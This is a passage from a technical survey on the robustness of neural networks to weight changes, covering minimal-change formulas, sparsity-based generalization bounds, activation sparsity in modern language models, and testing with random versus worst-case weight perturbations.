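where $e_t$ has 1 in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. The left-hand side is the sum of the products of matching entries in $\Delta$ and the matrix $(e_t-e_i)h^\top$. That matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt2\,\|h\|$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $\Delta$ must have a norm of at least $(s_t-s_i)/(\sqrt2\,\|h\|)$. The denominator is the same for every rival, so the runner-up $p$ is the cheapest to promote, and the smallest change is

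$$\Delta^*=-\frac{m}{2\|h\|^2}\,(e_t-e_p)\,h^\top,\qquad \|\Delta^*\|_F=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|h\|}.$$

This change lowers the correct class's score by half the margin and raises the runner-up's score by the same amount. Each weight changes in proportion to the hidden value it multiplies, so weights attached to inactive units don't change. In the example network, the norm of the change is $1.4/\sqrt2=0.990$, which equals the guaranteed radius for that layer. The guarantee is exact here because the scores are linear in the last layer's weights.

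### The first layer

A ReLU follows the first layer, so the calculation for that layer splits into cases, depending on which values entering the ReLU are positive. For $x=(1,0)$, those four values are originally 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8. Only the first column of $W_1$ matters for this input, and the size of the weight change equals the length of the change in the four values.

If units 3 and 4 stay off, the second class keeps a score of zero. Units 1 and 2 must then both fall to zero, which is the change of norm 1.0 described earlier. The alternative is to turn on unit 3 and bring it to some value $b>0$. Its value then rises by $0.6+b$, and units 1 and 2 must still fall by at least $1.4-b$ between them. The squared norm is therefore at least

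$$\frac{(1.4-b)^2}{2}+(0.6+b)^2,$$

which never drops below 4/3. Turning on unit 4, alone or with unit 3, costs more. The smallest first-layer change therefore has norm exactly 1.0, about 43% above the guarantee of 0.7.

This argument doesn't scale. A layer with 100 units has $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive units, and each may need its own calculation.

### A formula for any single layer

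Evans and Tanner avoid the cases in their Theorem 3.1 by fixing the desired scores in advance. The theorem gives the one-layer change itself, whereas Tsai and colleagues had bounded the effect of such a change.

Collect the inputs to layer $N$ in a matrix $R$, with one column for each input to the network, so that the layer computes $Z=W_NR$. The layers after it turn $Z$ into scores. Now choose the scores we want and find a matrix $Z^*$ that the later layers turn into them. The weight change must satisfy $\Delta R=Z^*-Z$, and the smallest one in the Frobenius norm is

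$$\Delta^*=(Z^*-Z)\,R^\dagger.$$

Here $R^\dagger$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which reverses the action of $R$ in every direction where $R$ has an effect and returns zero in the others. For a single column $r$ it is just $r^\top/\|r\|^2$, and the formula becomes

$$\Delta^*=\frac{(z^*-z)\,r^\top}{\|r\|^2},\qquad \|\Delta^*\|_F=\frac{\|z^*-z\|}{\|r\|}.$$

The required change in the layer's output is thus divided by the length of the layer's input. Any other solution is $\Delta^*$ plus a matrix $Q$ with $QR=0$. Adding $Q$ has no effect on the output for the given inputs, but because $Q$ is perpendicular to $\Delta^*$, its squared norm adds to the total, so $\Delta^*$ is the smallest solution.

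The theorem assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that near the current $Z$ we can work back from scores to the layer outputs that produce them. The target scores must also lie where this local inverse is defined.

For one input, every row of $\Delta^*$ is a multiple of $r^\top$, so the change has rank 1 and its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm. No other change that maps $r$ to $z^*-z$ has a smaller spectral norm, so the minimum is the same under both norms. If the target changes the scores of $k$ inputs and keeps the other scores fixed, the change has rank at most $k$, however large the layer's weight matrix is.

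### Preserving other inputs

The smallest change gets larger if it must also preserve the scores for another input. The second input from earlier, (0, 1), has hidden output (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). Suppose a last-layer change must tie the scores for (1, 0) at 0.7 while leaving both scores for (0, 1) unchanged. Each row of the change must then be perpendicular to (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), so only the part of $h$ perpendicular to that vector can affect the scores for (1, 0). That part has length 0.877, while $h$ has length 1, so the smallest change rises from 0.990 to $0.990/0.877\approx1.13$.

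The required change grows as the angle between the two hidden outputs shrinks. At 8 degrees, it is about seven times as large as it would be if the second input's scores did not have to be preserved. If the hidden outputs are parallel, no last-layer change can alter one input's scores while preserving the other's.

In a large dataset, the hidden outputs to be preserved can span a layer's whole input space, and then the only weight change that preserves them all is zero. For a layer with 512 inputs, this takes only 512 linearly independent examples. The pseudoinverse then gives a least-squares compromise, which may not alter the chosen prediction. Evans and Tanner also consider restricting the required change to the $k$ strongest directions in $R$, which can avoid a very large weight change that would barely affect the scores.

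### A test on a five-layer network

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network trained to sort points in the plane into four classes. They applied LeakyReLU after each of the first four layers. This function keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a small positive slope, so it can be inverted. For one input, they set the target scores by lowering the correct class's score by half the margin plus 0.001 and raising the runner-up's score by the same amount. The formula then gave the minimum weight change for each layer.

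They compared these minima with changes found by training. They froze the other layers and trained one weight matrix for 3,000 epochs on a loss that rewarded the wrong class and added a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the change. Training changed the predicted class for every layer at $\lambda$ = 1, only for layers 4 and 5 at $\lambda$ = 100, and for no layer at $\lambda$ = 200.

| Layer | Minimum from the formula | Largest trained change that kept the class | Smallest trained change that altered the class |
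|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.043 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.112 |

No trained change smaller than the formula's minimum altered the class. This is a fairly demanding test for layers 4 and 5, where the trained changes come within about 7% of the minimum. The test is much weaker for layers 1 and 2, where the successful changes were far larger than necessary because raising the wrong class's score keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed. In layer 2, training continued until the margin was −15.17, and it tried no changes of a size between 0.126 and 0.654.

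### When another output is cheaper

The formula gives the smallest weight change that produces one specified set of scores. The predicted class changes, however, whenever another class's score overtakes its own, whatever the exact scores are. In the last layer, splitting the margin equally between the two scores requires the smallest weight change, so the formula gives the true minimum. In an earlier layer, the later weights may make one score much easier to move than the other, so an equal split may not give the minimum.

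Suppose a layer outputs (0.2, 1), and the last layer, an invertible map, multiplies the first entry by 10 and the second by 1, giving scores of 2 and 1. If the earlier layer's input has length 1, moving both scores to 1.5 takes a weight change of norm about 0.50, which lowers the first entry by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.5. Lowering only the first entry, by 0.1, ties the scores at 1 with a weight change about a fifth as large.

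The five-layer experiment did not find such a shortcut, but its results for layer 2 do not rule one out. Two changes to that layer, of size 0.074 and 0.126, failed to alter the prediction and left margins of 3.18 and 1.53. A straight line through these points reaches a margin of zero at a change of about 0.17, which is below the stated minimum of 0.198. For layers 3, 4 and 5, the same calculation gives almost exactly the formula's values. The margin in layer 2 may not keep falling at the same rate, so the 0.17 estimate is only a reason to run the experiment with penalties between 1 and 100.

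Hidden layers usually have more units than there are classes, so many layer outputs lead to the same scores. The formula gives the smallest weight change for those scores only if $Z^*$ is the output that requires the smallest change. If a score is the sum of two units, we can lower it by 1 by subtracting 1 from one unit, a change with Euclidean norm 1, or 0.5 from each, a change with norm 0.71. Evans and Tanner note that the later map can have a nearby solution that isn't unique.

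A more direct approach is to require a positive margin for the desired class without fixing the exact scores. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting errors in transformer text classifiers, does this for a layer before the final classifier. It treats the scores as approximately linear in the changed weights, then finds the change with the smallest squared size that meets the margin requirements. Inputs that were already classified correctly only have to keep their predictions, which is easier than keeping their exact scores. Because of the linear approximation, the result may not be the smallest change for the original network.

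### What ReLU changes

ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the original value can't be recovered. In the example network, small changes to the values of units 3 and 4 don't change the second class's score. The later layers are therefore not locally invertible, and Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply as stated. It does apply where every relevant value is positive before and after the change, because ReLU then leaves those values unchanged.

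Evans and Tanner point out that we can still choose some $Z^*$ that produces the target scores, but this gives only an upper bound on the smallest change. Their equal split sets the target for both classes in the example network at 0.7. The smallest change that reaches this target lowers units 1 and 2 by 0.35 each and raises unit 3 from −0.6 to 0.7, with a norm of 1.39. The norm is 1.16 for a tie at 0.1 and 1.0 for a tie at zero, so the equal split, which is optimal in the last layer, overstates the first-layer minimum by 39%.

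For large networks, they replace the inverse of the later layers with a linear approximation based on derivatives at the trained weights. Applied to Phi-2, a language model with 32 transformer blocks, this suggested that later layers are more sensitive than earlier ones. They describe the approximation as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a certificate, and it would fail as a certificate in the example network. With the equal split as the target, it lowers units 1 and 2 by 0.35 each and leaves units 3 and 4 unchanged because their derivatives are zero. The resulting change has a norm of 0.495, which is below even the guaranteed radius. The scores end at 0.7 and 0, and the label does not change.

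*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) removes the obstacle by altering the network's structure. The original weights still determine which units are active, while a separate, editable copy determines their values. The scores then depend linearly on the changes to one layer, so linear programming can find the provably smallest repair, measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest one. That minimum applies only to the altered network. In the example network with its units' states fixed in this way, lowering units 1 and 2 by 0.7 each would tie the scores, with a weight change of Frobenius norm 0.99. With ordinary ReLUs, the same change leaves a margin of 0.1 because unit 2 stops at zero instead of reaching −0.1.

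### Changing several layers together

The effects of small changes in successive layers multiply. If a network multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1, we can halve the output by reducing one weight by 0.5, a change with norm 0.5, or by reducing both by 0.293, a change with norm 0.41. With ten such weights, reducing each by 0.067 is enough, and the norm is 0.21.

In the example network, the combined change of norm 0.93 described earlier is the smallest change to the two layers that alters the prediction. Switching off unit 2 takes a weight change of norm 0.6. This reduces the margin from 1.4 to 0.8 but the length of the hidden output only from 1 to 0.8, so the last-layer formula gives a required change of 0.71 instead of 0.99. The combined norm is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.71^2}\approx0.93$.

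Evans and Tanner observed the same effect in the ten-layer linear network described earlier, which had hidden layers of 32 units. They retrained either a single layer or layers 1 to $k$ together, with a penalty on the squared weight change in each case. The total change fell as $k$ grew. When they retrained a single layer, the change was largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, rose gradually with depth and fell again at the last. They attribute the gradual rise partly to the required change depending more on directions that the surrounding layers barely transmit. The loss also included the other 999 training points, so the sizes of these changes also reflect the attempt to preserve those points' labels.

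There is no comparable formula for several layers. Exact verifiers for ReLU networks often use linear constraints and on–off variables, which cannot express products of unknown weights. Wurm shows that, in general, the problem has no linear encoding of manageable size unless the complexity classes NP and the existential theory of the reals are equal. His proof uses weights that appear in two places, as in convolutional layers. The complexity is still unknown for networks in which every connection has its own weight and permitted interval.

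In practice, researchers search for small weight changes. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, used verification software to search within a single layer. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to several layers by splitting the network at a hidden layer. Their program tries different values for that layer. For each set of values, it finds a single-layer change on each side of the split that produces the desired result, then adds up the sizes of the changes. The total is not a convex function of the hidden values, so a search that always moves to the neighbouring values with the smallest total can get stuck, and the program does not guarantee the smallest change.

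Their toy network gives its two classes scores of 11 and −11, and they wanted the second class to win by at least 0.1. When only one layer could change, this took a total absolute weight change of 2.21. When two layers could change, the total fell to 2.11, because removing an early weight of 0.01 eliminated a signal that a later weight had greatly amplified.

On a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, allowing changes to two layers instead of only the last made the required change only slightly smaller. Refaeli and Katz ran 2,000 searches for changes that would correct one image, measuring size by the largest change to any weight. The average was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with only the last. When each change had to correct two images, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0464. A single search over three layers produced a change of 0.251 after up to an hour, larger than any of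 the 2,000 one-image changes to the last layer. Allowing changes to another layer can't raise the true minimum, so the search probably stopped far from it.

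## Applying sparsity-based bounds to trained networks

A bound that leaves out inactive units can guarantee a larger radius, but only if those units stay inactive while the weights change. Ramchandran Muthukumar and Jeremias Sulam examined this in two papers, using networks trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. In the first paper, they mostly measured the effects of changes to the input. In the second, they used a network's tolerance to weight changes to bound its error on new images.

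### Active units and changes to the input

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They used 2,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples), with a penalty that pushes the rows of each weight matrix towards being at right angles to each other. In a two-layer MNIST network, at most half of each layer's units were active for any test image. More units switched on or off as the researchers corrupted the images more strongly.

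Having half the units inactive is a modest level of sparsity, because a unit with random weights that are equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions is inactive half the time. A guarantee also depends on how far below zero the inactive units' values are before the ReLU, because a unit just below zero can switch on after a tiny change.

For input changes, the certified radius is the smaller of two distances: the distance within which a chosen set of inactive units stays off, and the margin divided by twice a Lipschitz constant computed without those units. In typical settings, this sparse constant was two to three times smaller than the global constant, which uses the full weight matrices. The certified radius grows by the same factor if the second distance is the limit, but it grows less if the inactive units are close to switching on.

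That two- to threefold gain doesn't apply to weight changes. For an input change, we can delete the rows and columns that are inactive for the image and compute the spectral norms of the remaining submatrices. For weight changes, Muthukumar and Sulam use a bound that covers every submatrix of a given size. It multiplies the length of the longest row by $\sqrt{1+\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the reduced babel function, a sum of the overlaps between rows.

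The babel bound can be loose enough to outweigh the gain from sparsity. For example, a matrix of 1,000 random unit-norm rows with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, has a spectral norm of about 2.1, but the babel bound for its 500-row submatrices is about 5. The bound falls below 2.1 only when a few dozen rows remain. The penalty on the angles between rows should reduce the overlaps, although 1,000 rows can't all be at right angles in 784 dimensions.

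### Turning weight tolerance into a bound on test error

*Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2023) bounds the share of new images that a trained network will misclassify. It starts from PAC-Bayes, a family of theorems about networks with randomly drawn weights. We first fix a probability distribution over weights, the prior, without looking at the training examples. After training, we choose another distribution, usually centred on the trained weights. With high probability, the average test error of networks drawn from this second distribution exceeds their average training error by at most about $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/(2m)}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the prior.

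Suppose both distributions add independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in layer $k$. If $P_k$ holds the weights at the centre of the prior, then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_k\frac{\|W_k-P_k\|_F^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

More noise makes the divergence smaller. With 55,000 examples and trained weights at distance 1 from the prior's centre, the divergence adds about 0.21 to the bound when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.11 when it is 0.02. Too much noise spoils the predictions, so the bound is better for a network that tolerates larger weight changes. Muthukumar and Sulam then use an argument from Nagarajan and Kolter to extend the result from the noisy networks to the trained network itself.

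Their Theorem 3 adds up three terms for a network with $K$ hidden layers:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{margin term}+\text{sparsity term}+\tilde O\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/m}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The margin term is the share of training images with a margin below $4\zeta\gamma$. The factor $\zeta$ bounds the size of the scores, using the worst submatrices of the permitted size. The factor $\gamma$ is the accumulated relative change from the layer-product bound. It equals $(1+\epsilon)^{K+1}-1$ if each of the $K+1$ weight matrices may change by a relative amount $\epsilon$.

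The sparsity term is $2K$ times the share of training images for which the required number of inactive units is not stable enough. The sparse local radius measures this stability. It is the largest relative change under which a chosen number of inactive units stay inactive. In every hidden layer, the radius must be at least three times the relative change accumulated up to that layer. Because of the factor $2K$, even a small share of failing images can raise the bound substantially. In a network with two hidden layers, the bound rises by 20 percentage points if 5% of the images fail.

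If we require two inactive units in the example network, $\zeta=2$ and the sparse local radius is 0.6, the amount by which unit 3's value must rise before the unit turns on. The margin of 1.4 allows relative changes of up to about 8% per layer, and the inactive units stay inactive under changes of up to 20%.

Requiring more inactive units leaves smaller submatrices, which can lower the margin threshold, but it also makes more images fail the stability test. To balance these effects, Muthukumar and Sulam go through the layers in order and, for each image, take the largest number of inactive units that passes the test. They then choose one requirement for the whole training set.

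Sparsity also affects how much noise the theorem permits. Let $n_k$ be the width of layer $k$ and $a_k$ the number of its units that may be active. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma_k=\frac{\epsilon_k\,\xi_k}{4\sqrt{2n_{\text{eff}}+\log\!\big(2(K+1)\sqrt m\big)}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\max_{k\le K}\frac{a_k\log n_k+a_{k-1}\log n_{k-1}}{2},$$

where $\xi_k$ bounds the length of the rows in layer $k$, counting only as many columns as there are inputs that may be active. Fewer active units give a smaller effective width $n_{\text{eff}}$ and therefore more noise.

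The gain from hidden sparsity is limited in a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, because the formula treats every pixel as active. For fixed $\epsilon_k$ and $\xi_k$, the permitted noise variance rises by 40% if only 500 hidden units can be active and doubles if only 100 can. Hidden sparsity can raise the variance to at most about 2.3 times its original value.

The experiments use a sharper version of the theorem, in which sparsity can even reduce the noise allowed, because the bound includes a penalty for not knowing in advance which units will be inactive. One of its two limits on the first layer's noise has a denominator of about 63 when all 1,000 hidden units may be active, 88 when 500 may be and 64 when 100 may be. This reduction is avoidable because no submatrix has a larger spectral norm than the whole matrix, so the denominator of 63 is valid at every level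 of sparsity. At moderate sparsity, then, any improvement has to come mainly from the lower margin threshold.

### The MNIST experiment

Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 units for 5,000 SGD steps, with 100 images per batch. They used between 20% and 100% of a 55,000-image training set. Even the narrowest network had 79,400 weights, more than the number of training images. During training, they penalized the squared Frobenius distance between the network's weights and the prior's central weights, averaged over layers.

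They tried two priors, one centred on a network with all weights at zero and the other on a network they had trained on 5% of the data. The theorem allows the second as long as the margin and sparsity terms use only the remaining images.

A bound on test error is non-vacuous if it is below 1, because the error can't exceed 100%. The bound was non-vacuous at width 100 with the prior trained on 5% of the data, but it stayed close to 1 with the zero prior. Muthukumar and Sulam describe the bounds for wider networks as "controlled", which is a weaker result. Even a non-vacuous bound may not be very informative here, because guessing at random among ten digits gives an error of 90%.

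The experiment doesn't show how much of the success at width 100 came from sparsity. The penalty and the partly trained prior both shrink the distance between the trained weights and the prior, which would help any PAC-Bayes bound. Muthukumar and Sulam compared priors, widths and amounts of data, but they didn't compare their bound with a version that requires no inactive units.

They also measured how much of each network could be active after small weight changes. The effective activity ratio is the number of weights that connect possibly active units, divided by the total number of weights. For each image, they treated the largest number of units that passes the stability test as inactive. In the example network, units 3 and 4 both pass for relative changes below 20%, which leaves 8 of the 16 weights and a ratio of 0.5. Between 20% and about 27%, only unit 4 passes and the ratio is 0.75.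 Above that, the ratio is 1.

At a relative change of 0.0001, wider networks had smaller ratios across the training data. The effect was stronger for smaller relative changes. Muthukumar and Sulam suggest that this is why their bounds didn't rise sharply with width. But the number of active weights can rise even when the ratio falls. If the ratio fell from 0.5 to 0.2 while the network grew from 80,000 to 800,000 weights, the number of active weights would rise from 40,000 to 160,000.

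A relative change of 0.0001 is also too small for a useful bound on test error. At width 100 with 55,000 images, it limits the noise on each first-layer weight to about 0.000003 times the length of the longest row. The term containing the divergence then exceeds 1 unless the whole first layer has moved from the prior by less than about 1/2,000 of that length. The bound is useful only at much larger relative changes, where fewer units are stable.

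This experiment tests a generalization bound, not the tolerable radius directly. The bound covers the error rate over all images, so it can be non-vacuous even if many individual images have a tiny tolerable radius.

### When different inputs use different units

A network may use only a few units for each input and still use all of them across a dataset. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, study how this sparsity affects generalization in networks with one hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units, at most $k$ of which are active for any allowed input. They bound the Rademacher complexity of this class of networks, a measure of how well some network in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1. The better the match, the weaker the guarantees about new data.

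For bounded weights and inputs and no biases, the complexity grows at most like $\sqrt{Nk/m}$, up to logarithmic factors. A standard bound that ignores sparsity grows like $N/\sqrt m$. With $N = 1{,}000$ units and $k = 10$ active per input, sparsity reduces the factor in front of $1/\sqrt m$ from 1,000 to 100. The factor would be about 10 if only the number of active units mattered.

This dependence on width is unavoidable in the worst case. To show this, Li and colleagues divide the hidden units into $N/k$ groups of $k$ identical units. Each group responds to one input direction, at right angles to all the others. Any one input activates only $k$ units, but each group's output weights can have their own sign. With 1,000 units in groups of 10, the network's outputs for 100 inputs can have any combination of signs.

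If the network has no biases, however, and the sparsity limit must hold for every input up to a given length, at most $2k$ units can have any effect. This is because, for an input $x$ at which no unit's value is exactly zero, every unit is active for either $x$ or $-x$, and each of these inputs can activate at most $k$ units. The example network reaches this limit, with two of its four units active for almost every input.

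Biases restore the dependence on width. A bias can set a unit's threshold high enough that the unit responds only to inputs within a small cap of the ball of allowed inputs. Li and colleagues place groups of units on caps that don't overlap, so no input activates more than one group, but each group can still have its own sign. Their construction works if the bias can be at least 0.87 times the largest value the weights alone can produce. The number of input dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. They don't claim that the dependence on width returns at exactly 0.87.

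The limit of $2k$ doesn't apply to the MNIST networks in the 2023 experiment, even though they have no biases, because the dataset doesn't include the negatives of its digit images. Li and colleagues warn that sparsity observed on training examples can't replace a limit that holds for every allowed input. Their theorem concerns a whole class of one-layer networks. It doesn't describe the stability of a particular trained network or give a weight radius.

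Different inputs can activate different units, which affects the radius when one guarantee has to cover many inputs. In the example network, units 1 and 4 are never active together because their rows point in opposite directions. Every pair that can be active together has rows at right angles and forms a submatrix with spectral norm 1. The sparse induced norm is the largest spectral norm among all submatrices of a stated size. For two-unit submatrices, it equals $\sqrt2$, the norm of the whole matrix, because it includes the pair 1 and 4. A bound that covers all two-unit submatrices therefore gains nothing from sparsity here, while a bound computed from the active pair does.

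### From small ReLU networks to current architectures

Muthukumar and Sulam's bounds depend on ReLU returning exactly zero for negative values. Most current language models don't use ReLU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as mostly using gated layers with smooth activation functions, either SiLU or GELU. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. In the row-vector notation common for these models, a SwiGLU layer computes

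$$\big(xW_{\text{up}}\odot\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}},\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

If we replace ReLU with SiLU in the example network, the margin happens to stay at 1.4, but units 3 and 4 now output about −0.21 and −0.25. Raising the value of unit 3 now lowers the margin immediately, at a rate of about 0.22, whereas with ReLU it has no effect until the value has risen by 0.6. GELU has the same problem.

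A modified theory could treat very small outputs, such as SiLU's output of about −0.03 for an input of −5, as zero and add an error term. But a layer with thousands of such units could still pass on a sizeable error, and in SwiGLU the other branch multiplies each of these small values. If both $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ change, their effects also multiply, so a single SwiGLU layer has the difficulty that ReLU networks have only when several layers change.

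*Stochastic activations* (2025) compares SiLU and ReLU in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. SiLU produced no exact zeros. Switching to ReLU for the final stage of training made about 80% of the activations zero, but the model was not competitive. Randomly varying the activation function earlier in training produced a ReLU model with both high sparsity and competitive performance.

A small weight change can switch on even a unit that outputs exactly zero. In a ReLU model from the same work, a large fraction of the rows in the first feed-forward matrix had less than 1/1,000 of the average row length. The value that such a row produces before the ReLU must be close to zero, so even if the unit is inactive for every input the model receives, changing its row by about 1/1,000 of the average row length could switch it on. A count of zeros would include this unit, but its sparse local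 radius is at most about 0.001.

Work on language models often measures how many small activations one can set to zero before performance suffers. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* found that larger models tend to tolerate more of this. That could help save computation, but the result concerns average performance, so it does not establish a guaranteed radius, which requires the same units to remain negligible under every weight change of a given size.

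Biases are easier to include. Muthukumar and Sulam say that their analysis can be extended to networks with biases, where a unit's distance from switching on depends on its bias as well as its weights. But rescaling each layer's rows to a standard length, as they do, no longer preserves the predictions when there are biases, so they would also have to search over the row lengths.

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, needs a separate analysis. It usually gives every permitted position a positive weight, so no position drops out exactly. It also calculates these weights from a product of two learned matrices, so changes to the two matrices multiply. Normalization layers complicate the analysis further because they divide a vector by its own scale. If that scale is 0.1, the division can make an earlier error ten times larger, and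 a product of weight-matrix norms doesn't include this factor.

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to the exact sparsity of ReLU. A small routing layer scores many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input only to those with the highest scores. An unselected expert contributes exactly zero, whatever its internal activation function, so its weights can change by any amount without affecting the output for that input, as long as the routing stays the same.

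The guarantee then has to cover the router. For a linear router with input $h$ and a gap $g$ between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one, the earlier last-layer formula shows that a change to the router's weights can alter the selection only if its Frobenius norm is at least $g/(\sqrt2\,\|h\|)$. With a gap of 0.01 and an input of length 1, this is about 0.007. Changes to earlier layers can also alter the selection by changing $h$. A ReLU unit's output rises gradually from zero when the unit switches on, but a newly selected expert can add a large output at once. No finite Lipschitz constant covers such a jump, so the guaranteed radius has to stop where the routing could change, unless a separate bound shows that the new expert would not change the prediction.

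## Testing trained networks with random and worst-case weight changes

For most large networks, the guaranteed radius is tiny or nobody knows how to calculate it. Researchers can instead change the weights, run the network and see whether its predictions change. This works for any architecture, but the results depend heavily on how they choose the weight changes.

### A test procedure

The tester first decides which inputs to use, which layers may change and what to record. If ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty predictions have changed. It is therefore better to record the share of changed predictions and the margins as well as accuracy.

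We should measure the size of each change relative to the layer's weights, for example at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. To make a random change of 1%, we draw a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers and scale it until its Frobenius norm is 1% of the layer's. Doing this for every chosen layer gives one random direction, which we can test at all five sizes. In a large layer, such a change is almost at right angles to the existing weights, so it mostly rotates them. At a relative size of 10%, the weights rotate by about 5.7 degrees and their norm grows by only 0.5%.

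The number of trials matters too. If 300 random weight changes of the same size all leave a prediction unchanged, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of directions would alter it at that size. A report should give the number of trials and the worst result as well as the average.

To look for harmful directions, we calculate the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights and take a small step against it. If the total change exceeds the size limit, we scale it back to the limit. We repeat this until the margin turns negative or we run out of steps. It helps to run the search against several rival classes and from several random starting points. When a search succeeds, we lower the limit and search again. Any smaller change we find that breaks the prediction gives a tighter upper bound on the tolerable radius.

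One test searches for a separate weight change for each image, while another searches for a single change that harms many images at once. A single shared change can't break more predictions than changes tailored to each image. If the aim is to lower accuracy in general, the search should use one set of images and the final count of wrong predictions should use another.

If a search fails to find a weight change that alters the prediction, one may still exist, as the example network shows. Suppose that only the first layer may change and that ties go to class 1. The search lowers units 1 and 2 until both are off and the scores tie at 0. Units 3 and 4 are also off, so every derivative is zero and the search stops, even if the size limit is 10. Yet a change of norm just above 1.16 turns on unit 3 and gives class 2 the higher score. A random starting point at distance 2 turns on unit 3 about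 one time in five, and the search can then succeed.

### Why random changes look harmless

Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the $N$ weights that may change. For a small change $\Delta$,

$$m(W+\Delta)\approx m(W)+g\cdot\Delta.$$

The worst change of norm $r$ points directly against $g$ and lowers the margin by $r\|g\|$. A random change of the same norm is $ru$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The squares of its $N$ entries add up to 1 and no direction is special, so the component of $u$ along $g$ has an average square of $1/N$. The typical change in the margin is therefore

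$$\frac{r\,\|g\|}{\sqrt N},$$

which is the worst-case amount divided by $\sqrt N$. For a million weights, that is a factor of 1,000. The first layer of the example network has only eight weights, so the factor is 2.8. At norm 1.0, a random change typically moves the margin by about 0.5, while the worst one removes all 1.4.

Running more random trials hardly helps find the worst case. With a million weights, the largest effect among 1,000 random directions is about 0.3% of the worst-case effect, and among a million directions it is about 0.5%. The chance that any one random direction reaches 1% is less than 1 in $10^{23}$.

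The gap between the effects of worst-case and random changes can be smaller if we measure a change by the most it moves any single weight. The worst change then moves every weight by $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction, while a random change moves each weight up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. If $k$ weights have equally large derivatives and the rest have zero derivatives, the worst change typically has $\sqrt k$ times the effect of a random one, however many other weights there are.

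This assumes that the margin is linear in the weights. In a ReLU network, this holds for a change to one layer until the change switches a unit in that layer or a later one on or off. When several layers change, the changes also multiply each other, which adds curvature even if no unit switches. Smooth activation functions add curvature however small the change is. A simple check is to halve the change and see whether the effect on the margin also halves.

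Once units start to switch on or off, random noise can do more damage than the linear estimate predicts. Suppose that 1,000 inactive units each have a value of −0.1 before the ReLU and connect to a rival class's score with a weight of 1. Their derivatives are zero, so they add nothing to the estimate. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each value gives each unit an average output of about 0.008, which raises the rival's score by about 8. These outputs add up because a ReLU's output can't be negative. If the outgoing weights had mixed signs, most of the effect would cancel.

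### The region around a trained network

Random directions can also help estimate how much of weight space behaves like a given network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) moved the trained weights in a random direction until the network's outputs had changed by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. They repeated this for many directions and combined the distances into a *local volume*. In the version they mainly used, the local volume is the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in the surrounding region of similar behaviour.

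For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated this probability at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Tiny probabilities are normal with so many weights. Even if each of 31 million weights only had to land in the correct half of its range, the probability would be about 1 in $10^{9{,}300{,}000}$.

The estimates are difficult because the region is much longer in some directions than in others. If it is an ellipsoid with half-axes $R_1,\dots,R_N$, the distance $R$ to its edge in a random direction is roughly given by

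$$\frac{1}{R^2}\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{1}{R_i^2}.$$

Suppose that one of a million half-axes has length 0.01 and the others have length 1. Almost every random direction gives a distance of about 0.995, although the edge is only 0.01 away in the worst direction. A test that uses only random directions would overestimate the worst-case radius by a factor of about 100.

Random directions also miss the long axes, where much of the volume lies. If a region has 1,000 half-axes, half of length 1 and half of length 100, the distance to its edge in a typical direction is 1.4, but its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. Using the typical distance would underestimate the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer stores during training. They say it is unclear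 how close their estimates are to the true volume.

Local volume tended to shrink during training. Another experiment compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, one trained normally and the other "poisoned" with an added loss term that encouraged errors on a separate set of images. The poisoned network did worse on new data and had a smaller local volume by the end of training.

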